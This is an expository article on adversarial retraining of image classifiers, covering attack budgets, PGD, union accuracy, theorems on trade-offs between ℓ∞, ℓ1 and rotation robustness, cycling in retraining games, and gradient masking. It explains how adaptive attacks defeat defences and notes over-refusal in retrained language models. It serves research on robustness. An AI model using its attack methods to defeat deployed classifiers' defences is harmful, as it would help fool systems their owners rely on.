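# Adversarial retraining against a single attacker: its cost in other robustness, ordinary performance and compute

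## What adversarial retraining is and how its side effects are measured

Adversarial retraining means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an attack produces, so that the model resists that attack. People mostly use it to repair models already in service. For example, if someone finds a way to alter pictures so that a company's image classifier mislabels them, the company trains the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels until the attack stops working. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a case, in which an organisation deploys a model that resists the attacks known at the time, a research group later publishes a new kind of attack, and anyone can exploit the weakness until the organisation updates the model.

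After retraining, the original attack fails, but retraining also changes the weights that the model uses for everything else. The model may therefore be weaker against another attack or perform worse on ordinary pictures. An attacker may also be able to build a new version of the original attack against the new weights.

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, because researchers can specify exactly what an attacker may do to an image. Adversarial retraining is also used for game-playing agents, which train against a hostile opponent, and for language models, which train on prompts that previously got them to answer requests they should refuse.

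### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In images, the change can be too small to see. Researchers define the problem by fixing an attack type, which is a family of allowed manipulations, and an attack budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Without a limit, an attacker could repaint a picture of a cat as a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer.

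An image is a long list of numbers, and an attack adds a list of changes to it. The most common budgets cap the overall size of these changes, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose an attack changes three colour values by 3, −4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign, which is 4. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring sign, which is 7.

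The same change to an image can be within budget under one of these measures and far over budget under another. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method, uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who shifts every number by 8/255, about 0.03, stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, slightly over budget, and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, eight times the budget. An attacker who instead changes one number from 0 to 1 stays within the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, but the change is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. So training on ℓ∞ attacks, however long it lasts, can leave out the kind of change an ℓ1 attacker would make.

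Other attacks rotate or warp the picture, shift its colours or add artificial fog. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend these budgets as a well-defined test that a model should pass before anyone trusts it against less clearly defined attacks.

### The training objective and the attack inside it

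Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that says how wrong the model is on an example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

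Here θ is the weights, x an input drawn from the data 𝒟, y its correct label, L the loss, and 𝒮 the set of changes δ that the budget allows. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

This formula explains most of the worries about side effects. It has no term for changes outside 𝒮, so training may raise or lower the model's resistance to them without affecting the objective. It constrains performance on unmodified inputs a little more, because 𝒮 includes "no change" and the loss on a clean image therefore cannot exceed the worst-case loss. But that bound is loose, and ordinary accuracy can still fall substantially.

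Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so it is usually approximated with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it makes the model's error worse.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction.
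4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where Π is the pulling back. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, with seven steps of size 2. A value of 100 may then end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The trainer updates the weights on the finished images with their original labels, then attacks the next batch afresh using the new weights. (All those gradient passes are why the method is expensive.) For an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For ℓ1 the steepest step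 changes a single value at a time, which is so slow that Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, replaced it with a step that changes many values at once.

The method is older than PGD. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it practical with a one-step attack that moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. They weighted the loss on clean and attacked images equally in training, and the error rate on attacked handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with a large budget, a network trained on the one-step attack can overfit to the narrow set of examples the attack generates, and it then has no resistance to PGD with the same budget.

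Retraining can mean training from scratch, which begins with random weights, or fine-tuning, which continues from a finished model and is much shorter. Dai and colleagues, for example, train for 100 passes over the data at first and for 10 when a new attack arrives. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose robustness or accuracy it already has, particularly if the owner trains on the new attack alone, with no replay of earlier attacks or ordinary data (naive retraining). Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, use about the most direct design for detecting such losses. They take a classifier that already resists ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tune it for three passes on one attack type, and record how its accuracy changes on each attack type they study.

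### Clean, robust, average and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack, at a stated budget, has altered every one. With several attacks there are two common summaries. Write cᵢⱼ = 1 if the model classifies input j correctly under attack i, and 0 if it does not. For n attacks and N inputs,

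$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{ij} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{union}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_{i}\, c_{ij}$$

Average accuracy is the mean of a model's robust accuracies against each attack. Union accuracy counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so it can never exceed the lowest of those accuracies. It is the right measure against an attacker who can pick whichever attack works. Suppose that one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools it on images 4 to 6. The robust accuracies are 60% and 70%, which average 65%, but the union accuracy is 40% because the model classifies only images 7 to 10 correctly under both attacks.

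The choice between average and union accuracy can change how robust a model appears. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ℓ∞ attacks alone, it got 71.0% right under ℓ∞ attack. Its average accuracy over ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was 44.9%, but its union accuracy was 16.4%. Readers also have to check how a paper defines "union", because *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term for the average of two robust accuracies.

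All of these numbers except clean accuracy depend on ε. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately chose mismatched budget ranges for part of their data, which made ℓ1 and warping attacks look stronger than the full results warranted. They recommend testing each attack over a range of budgets, from those that barely reduce the accuracy of a model trained on that attack to those that greatly reduce it or confuse people. For the same reason, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) treat robust accuracy as a curve over ε in *Adversarial Frontiers*. When they moved ε away from its usual value for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

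### Four outcomes and the baseline for judging them

Retraining on one attack can fall short in four ways that people often confuse. Non-transfer means that the model gains little or nothing against another attack. Negative transfer means that the model becomes weaker against another attack, which Tramèr and Boneh proved unavoidable for certain pairs of attacks on a simple artificial task. Negative transfer is usually called forgetting when it undoes something the model had been trained to do. Loss of ordinary performance appears as lower clean accuracy in a classifier and often as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in a language model. Finally, the retrained model may fail against an adaptive attack, which is one developed against that model itself. The figures below are invented.

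| Test (invented figures, % correct) | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 92 | 87 | Loss of ordinary performance |
| Attack A, images stored from the incident | 12 | 80 | The repair as its owner sees it |
| Attack A, rebuilt against the model under test | 12 | 34 | Partial defeat by an adaptive attack |
| Attack B | 5 | 6 | Non-transfer |
| Attack C | 58 | 41 | Negative transfer |
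| Rebuilt A and C, average | 35 | 37.5 | Rises despite the loss on C |
| Rebuilt A and C, union | 11 | 27 | Rises despite the loss on C |

In this example, both summary measures rose even though the model lost 17 points against attack C. Establishing negative transfer therefore requires separate figures for each attack, before and after retraining. Union accuracy may be the most important number for security, but it doesn't show whether the model lost robustness to any individual attack.

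A model's scores before retraining matter as much as its scores afterward, but many papers omit the earlier scores and compare the retrained model with a specialist, a model trained on the attack used in the test. The classifier that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞ attacks looks weak in that comparison, because its scores imply about 19% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, while the ℓ1 specialist reached 66.2%. But the undefended model scored zero, so training on ℓ∞ attacks produced a small gain in robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

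Scores relative to specialists are common in this field. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranks defences by how close each comes to the best model for each attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar score, averaged over six attacks absent from training, on which 100 means parity with specialists. An undefended classifier scored 14.0, one given ℓ∞ training with ε = 8 scored 42.2, and one trained with ε = 32 scored 31.8. Clean accuracy fell across the same three models, from 86.7% to 79.8% to 70.8%. The ε = 32 model scored better than the undefended one but worse than the ε = 8 one, so whether its training did damage depends on which of the two it replaced. For the owner of a deployed system, the sensible baseline is the model being replaced.

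Experiments that start from undefended models can also miss negative transfer. If a model already gets nothing right under some attack at a given budget, retraining cannot lower its accuracy there, however much the same retraining would have harmed a model with robustness to lose.

### Why the test needs a new attack

Rerunning the stored inputs that caused a failure is the easiest way to check a repair, but it is a very poor check. Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network on images made by running PGD against an ordinary copy of the same network. Its accuracy was 86.0%, close to its 87.3% on clean images. When they ran the same seven-step attack on the trained network itself, accuracy fell to 50.0%, and with twenty steps it fell to 45.8%. The training still made the network more robust, but the gain was about half of what the stored images suggested.

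Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attack must take the change into account, so each round of retraining makes the previous round's test out of date. Adaptive testing is hard to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, although the designers of nearly all of them had done some adaptive testing. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

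Standard test suites help, but they can overestimate robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks as a check. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper estimate because a better attack can only lower it, so a high score may reflect either a strong model or a weak attack.

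Gradient masking can distort the measurements of a model's robustness both before and after retraining. It occurs when the gradient stops pointing towards harmful changes to the input although such changes still exist, so PGD fails and the model looks safe. Tramèr and Boneh found this on handwritten digits. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks also appeared to resist gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Attacks that only query the model's decisions broke it, and its true accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 11.3%, against 8.5% for an undefended network. If PGD had been the only test, the network would have appeared to gain a lot of robustness that had not in fact transferred. Conversely, if the old model masked its gradients and the retrained one does not, PGD will show a loss of robustness that the old model never had.

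## Theory: when resisting one attack means yielding to another

Poor training can cause a model to lose robustness to one attack as it learns to resist another, in which case better training would fix the problem. But the loss can also be unavoidable, because every feature a classifier could use may be vulnerable to one attack or the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this happens in an artificial task simple enough to work through by hand. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss in real models this explains.

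### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task is to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from d + 1 numbers. One of them, x₀, is a strong feature: it equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α. When d is large, the noise in any one weak feature swamps its signal, but the sum of them all is still informative because the signals add up while the noise partly cancels. (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had devised the task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) to study the cost of robustness in clean accuracy.)

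Which features are safe depends on the attack. A small ℓ∞ attack can reverse all the weak features at once but hardly moves x₀, while an ℓ1 attack can reverse x₀ but barely changes a sum of thousands of weak features.

Tramèr and Boneh set the ℓ∞ budget at 2η and the ℓ1 budget at 2. Write R∞(f) and R₁(f) for the error rates of a classifier f under the two attacks. Their Theorem 1 is that, for every classifier f,

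$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_\infty(f) + R_1(f)\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 is wrong half the time under either attack, and no classifier has a lower average error across the two attacks.

The proof uses two attacks that turn examples with opposite labels into the same kind of input. When the label is +1, the ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature, which moves each mean from η to −η. The altered input has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. When the label is −1, the ℓ1 attacker produces the same combination by replacing x₀ with −x₀, an ℓ1 change of exactly 2. The two altered inputs are indistinguishable, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument holds with all the signs reversed. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and better attacks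 within the same budgets can only lower the total.

For example, let d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95. Then η = 0.02, the ℓ∞ attacker may change each number by up to 0.04, and the sum of the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100.

A classifier that uses only x₀ misclassifies 5% of clean inputs. The ℓ∞ attacker can move x₀ from 1 to 0.96, which doesn't change its sign, so the error stays at 5%. The ℓ1 attacker flips the sign of every correct x₀, which raises the error to 100%.

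A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the weak features' sum misclassifies 2.3% of clean inputs. When the label is +1, the ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum's mean only from 200 to 198, which raises the error to 2.4%. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by 400, to −200, which raises the error to 97.7%.

The table also includes a classifier that uses all the features. It adds 74 times the sign of x₀ to the sum, which is close to the best weighting for clean inputs.

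| Classifier | Clean error | Error under ℓ∞ attack | Error under ℓ1 attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features | 0.8% | 90.1% | 10.6% | 50.3% |
| Strong feature only | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Weak features only | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |

Suppose the owner of the first classifier sees it fail under ℓ∞ attack and retrains it on such attacks until it relies on x₀ alone. The ℓ∞ error falls from about 90% to 5%, but the ℓ1 error rises from about 11% to 100%, and the clean error from 0.8% to 5%. The retraining has caused both negative transfer and a loss of ordinary performance, and no change of training settings could have prevented the negative transfer.

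Theorem 1 caps the sum of the two accuracies at 100%, so a model with 95% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack can have at most 5% under ℓ1 attack. If the model had more than 5% under ℓ1 attack before retraining, it must have lost some of that accuracy. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't imply a loss.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument from this pair of norms to any ℓp and ℓq attacks with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. They also cite an earlier proof of a trade-off between robustness to ℓ∞ and to ℓ2 attacks, for data on two concentric spheres.

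### Rotations, translations and combined attacks

For Theorem 2, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the attacker rotate or shift the picture. The weak features are interchangeable, so the attacker gains only by moving x₀ to one of N positions among them. Here x₀ becomes a noisy number centred on y, so that its value alone does not identify it. If a classifier relies on x₀, the attacker can defeat it by moving x₀. The classifier can instead ignore all N positions and sum the remaining weak features, but then an ℓ∞ attack defeats it.

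Any classifier's average error over ℓ∞ attacks and rotation-translations is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N). This bound approaches one half as N grows, since one odd value is harder to spot among more noisy ones. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49 positions. In that case, with α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% under ℓ∞ attack, and a different one has an error below 10% under shifts. By the paper's numerical estimate, any single classifier has an average error of roughly 42.5% or more across the two attacks.

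An attacker can also combine attacks, for instance by using 40% of one budget and 60% of the other on the same input. Against a linear classifier, which adds up its features with fixed weights, mixing two norm-bounded attacks gains nothing, because the damage is a weighted average of what each attack does at full strength and so cannot exceed the larger of the two. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations can gain something, because moving x₀ to the next position may do as much harm as moving it across the grid, which leaves budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this mixture succeeds on some inputs where each attack fails at full strength, and the networks they trained behaved in much the same way.

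A non-linear classifier that resists ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks separately can still fail when an attacker mixes the two. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η, an ℓ1 budget of 3, α = 2 and a strong feature, x₀, that is right about 97.7% of the time. Their classifier uses only the sign of x₀, so pushing x₀ a long way does no more harm than pushing it just past zero. It errs on at most 35% of inputs even when the attacker picks the better of the two attacks for each input. But an attacker who uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one third of the ℓ1 budget can set x₀ to 0 and move the mean of every weak feature to 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

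The same construction shows how much Theorem 1 depends on its attack budgets. When the ℓ∞ budget falls from 2η to 1.5η, a classifier can resist each attack reasonably well, even though the ℓ1 budget rises from 2 to 3. "Mutually exclusive" therefore describes the two attacks at particular budgets on particular data, not ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks in general.

### The same conflict as a game

In games, researchers call the agent under attack the victim and the opponent trained to beat it the adversary. Suppose the victim always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An adversary learns to play paper. The victim's owner retrains it against paper alone, so the victim switches to scissors.

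| Victim's play | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The retrained victim's score rises by 2 against paper and falls by 1 against both rock and scissors. Its worst-case score has not improved. A new adversary plays rock, so the owner retrains the victim to play paper. The next adversary plays scissors, so the owner retrains the victim to play rock again. Each of the three rounds of retraining defeats the adversary it targets, but the victim ends up with its original strategy.

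Self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version, assumes that an agent that beats its latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this is false in any game with cycles. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on training agents for continuous control, also cites such cycles as a reason self-play often fails to converge in practice.

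The equal mixture guarantees an average score of at least zero, and no strategy can guarantee more, because an opponent can copy any strategy and draw on average. An owner who retrains only against the latest adversary will never arrive at the mixture, because some single move always does better against a predictable opponent. Replay can lead towards it, as in fictitious play, where each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the players' average behaviour then approaches the equal mixture, but this is not guaranteed in every game. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts Lloyd Shapley's 1964 proof that fictitious play can spiral away from the equilibrium for good in a three-move game much like rock-paper-scissors. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) shows that, for a closely related learning process, the payoffs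 determine whether a rock-paper-scissors game settles down or cycles forever.

Classifiers can cycle too, even with only one attack type. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved this for linear classifiers on data with one strong feature and many weak ones. In each round, the attacker computes the best ℓ∞ attack on the current classifier, and the trainer fits a new classifier to the attacked data. Suppose a weak feature has mean 0.01 for label +1 and the attack budget is 0.02.

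1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, so the attacker subtracts 0.02 and the mean becomes −0.01.
2. The trainer fits a classifier to this data, and the weight becomes negative.
3. The attacker now adds 0.02 to the original value, the mean becomes 0.03, and the next classifier has a positive weight again.

With enough weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, alternating retraining never settles on fixed weights. The only stable solution gives the weak features no weight. A trainer can find it by choosing weights that do well under the worst attack on those same weights. Balcan and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data with about 2,000 weak features and a strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating retraining gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the second approach gave 70% on both.

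Alternating training can lose much more robustness when the trainer takes more steps in each round. When Balcan and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, the two approaches were about equally robust with one gradient step per round. The robust accuracy of alternating training fell by about 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. Standard PGD training refreshes its attacks after every small update, so it should lose less robustness this way than an owner who fully fits the model to a stored batch of attacks and then waits for the next incident. This is an extrapolation from linear models, but it is a reason to be wary of naive retraining in particular.

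Randomizing is the classifier's counterpart to the equal mixture. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the classifier and the attacker may randomize, and suggests that random classifiers could be substantially more robust than fixed ones. In the worked example, the owner could toss a coin for each input to choose between the strong-feature and weak-feature classifiers. The error would then be about 51% under either attack, whereas using one classifier alone would give an error of 100% or 97.7% under the attack that hurts it more. Randomizing helps only if the attacker commits before the toss, and 51% is still no better than guessing, because Theorem 1 also covers random classifiers.

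### Whether real data leave room for a robust classifier

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesise only that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak features. The results about cycling have similar limits. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), earlier theory of adversarial training as a game had analysed equilibria only in toy settings such as Gaussian features and linear models.

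These impossibility proofs all require that an attacked +1 example can look identical, or nearly identical, to an attacked −1 example. If attacks within budget cannot make images of different classes coincide, even when both are altered, then a perfectly robust classifier exists in theory.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image collections overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. The usual attack budget is 0.031, so attacking both images can bring them closer by at most 0.062. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the budget is the same and the smallest training distance was 0.094, after excluding three duplicate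 or very noisy examples. Handwritten digits and a subset of ImageNet had far more room between classes.

They then proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of size up to r. An image moved by r is still at most r from its own class and at least r from any other. The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used, and that Tramèr and Boneh adopted, fails this condition. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features have unbounded noise, so any input could in principle come from either label.

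Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic and that training methods are at fault. Their measurements support at least the claim about training methods. A CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so it fit the attacks it trained on but generalized poorly to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the SVHN network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. Because both improved, the original network could not have been at the limit of an unavoidable trade-off. On CIFAR-10, however, adding dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

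The existence proof does not show that a network of reasonable size can be robust. The nearest-class classifier requires every image that each class could contain, and the separation figures come from finite collections, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that this can happen. They construct well-separated classes that a simple linear rule can tell apart, yet a network needs a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension to achieve low robust test error. The points sit on a grid, and one extra coordinate lies slightly above or below ½ according to the label. An ordinary classifier can use that coordinate, but an attacker can erase the difference, so a robust classifier must store the label of nearly every grid point because the labels follow no pattern. A grid with ten positions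 along each of 20 axes already has 10²⁰ points. Robustly fitting a finite training set takes far fewer parameters, roughly proportional to the number of examples times the dimension, which matches the gap between training and test images that Yang and colleagues saw.

Li and colleagues conjecture from this that the limited expressive power of practical networks, rather than the training algorithms, explains low robust test accuracy. But their grid is a worst case, and natural images are not labelled at random. They also prove that if the data lie on a suitably smooth surface of low dimension k, the required network size grows exponentially with k rather than with the number of pixels. They cite evidence that handwritten digits of 784 pixels reduce to nearly 10 dimensions. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalization, and emphasizes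 the amount of training data. If that is right, the trade-off is not inevitable, but a better loss function alone will not remove it.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a different impossibility result. They assume that a smooth function generates images from a long list of random numbers, and show that small changes can then fool every classifier. Suppose the list has 10,000 numbers, the function never stretches distances, and no class makes up more than half the data. Then a change of size 2 is enough to alter the classifier's answer on more than 80% of images, although a typical image has size about 100. The bound also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore point out that if people do withstand small changes, natural images do not come from such a function. In that case, the theorem may not rule out robust classifiers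 for natural images.

The theory shows that perfect robustness to all admissible changes is incompatible with high accuracy for particular distributions and budgets, but the separation result is a counterexample to this as a general rule. Later papers sometimes state the theory too broadly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites theoretical results for the view that no model can combine the two. In practice, *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary models' accuracy than early ones did but still fall substantially short, especially on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

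Most of this dispute is about the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy under a single attack type. Yang and colleagues measured distances only in ℓ∞, so their results don't show whether one classifier could resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Two images 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ could differ in only one colour value, and an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 could easily turn one into the other. Photographs of different things normally differ in thousands of values, so such pairs are probably rare, and a classifier robust to both attacks probably exists for most image collections. If so, the negative transfer that is unavoidable in the artificial task (Theorem 1) can in principle be avoided for photographs, but experiments are needed to show whether training avoids it.

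## Experiments that train on one attack and test on many

To measure how far robustness to one attack carries over to others, researchers train one model per attack and run every attack on every model. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test attack. Adding a row for an undefended model lets them tell whether training against one attack failed to improve robustness to another (non-transfer) or reduced it (negative transfer).

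### Pixel changes and rotations on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh built such a grid to see whether the conflict in their theorems also appears with photographs. They trained copies of one large network on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ attacker could change every colour value by up to 4/255, and the ℓ1 attacker could make changes totalling at most 2000/255, or about 7.8. A third attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images.

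| Trained on | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Rotations and shifts | Union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Union of ℓ∞ and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 71.0 | 16.4 | about 9.0 | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 53.4 | 66.2 | – | 53.1 | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0 | – | about 82.6 | – | 0.0 |

The two values marked "about" follow from averages in the paper. The ℓ∞-trained network averaged 40.0% over ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, so it must have scored 2 × 40.0 − 71.0 = 9.0% under rotations. The same calculation gives 18.8% under ℓ1 attack, slightly more than the 16.4% that the paper lists for the strongest ℓ1 attack on each image.

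Despite its low union accuracies, the ℓ∞-trained network was more accurate than the undefended one under both second attacks, though the gain under rotations was only about 31 of the 1,000 images. This is a failure of robustness to transfer. The experiment could hardly have shown a loss of robustness, because the undefended network had almost none to lose. Clean accuracy clearly fell, from 95.7% to 92.0% with ℓ∞ training and to 90.8% with ℓ1 training.

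Robustness transferred much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than the other way round. The network trained only on ℓ1 attacks got 53.4% right under ℓ∞ attack. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 119.6%, whereas Theorem 1 caps the total at 100% in the artificial task. At these budgets, the trade-off between the two kinds of robustness is therefore less severe on CIFAR-10 than on the artificial data.

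Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network on both attacks, using whichever one raised the loss more on each image. If the two kinds of robustness did not compete, a single network could match both specialists, and its union accuracy could be as high as the lower of their two scores, 66.2%. The jointly trained network reached 61.1%, with 65.7% under ℓ∞ attack and 62.5% under ℓ1 attack. For ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, joint training reached a union accuracy of 65.7%, against an ideal of 71.0%. Training against both attacks therefore left union accuracy about five points below the ideal in each case.

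At least some of that lost accuracy comes from the training method. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black areas at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh note that a simple rule could send pictures with black areas to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist, which would give the ideal average accuracy of 76.8%. Joint training did not find this solution and reached 73.0% at best. The jointly trained networks classified every attacked training image correctly and fell short only on new images, the same generalization gap that Yang and colleagues found with a single attack.

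A network trained jointly on several attacks is still vulnerable to an attacker who combines them on the same image, using part of each attack's perturbation budget. Combining ℓ∞ noise with rotations lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, while combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

More recent results suggest that adding a second attack to training reduces robustness to the first by an amount that depends heavily on the network and the training method. *Generalist++* compares training on ℓ∞ attacks alone (budget 8/255) with training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together (ℓ2 budget 128/255). In a small CIFAR-10 network, adding ℓ2 attacks lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 44.4% to 39.5% and raised accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 57.0% to 61.3%. In a wider network, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell by only half a point, while accuracy under ℓ2 attack rose by nine points.

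The paper's proposed method trains a separate copy of the network on each attack and periodically averages the copies' weights. In the wider network, it reached 53.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 68.1% under ℓ2 attack, both well above ℓ∞ training alone. The method also keeps a running average of the weights over time, which may account for part of the improvement. Whatever the cause, standard training on one attack leaves room to improve robustness to that attack and to others at the same time.

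### How gradient masking faked robustness on handwritten digits

Gradient masking would have made the handwritten-digit results in the grid badly wrong if Tramèr and Boneh had relied on gradient-based attacks. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2, their ℓ∞-trained network appeared to be 78.1% accurate, compared with 74.7% for the ℓ2-trained network, but its true accuracy was only 11.3%. Under ℓ1 attacks, its accuracy was 66.9% against their gradient-based attack and 12.1% against the strongest attack on each image. The undefended network scored 12.4% on the latter test, so ℓ∞ training had not improved robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

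The explanation lies in the network's first layer. Most pixels in these pictures are either 0 or 1 (ink), and the ℓ∞ attacker can change each by at most 0.3. Training found an easy defence against this, a filter that outputs

$$\max\big(0,\; a\,(x - 0.3)\big)$$

for a pixel of value x and some positive constant a. A background pixel can rise only to 0.3 under ℓ∞ attack, where the filter still outputs zero. The attacker's changes to the background therefore never get through.

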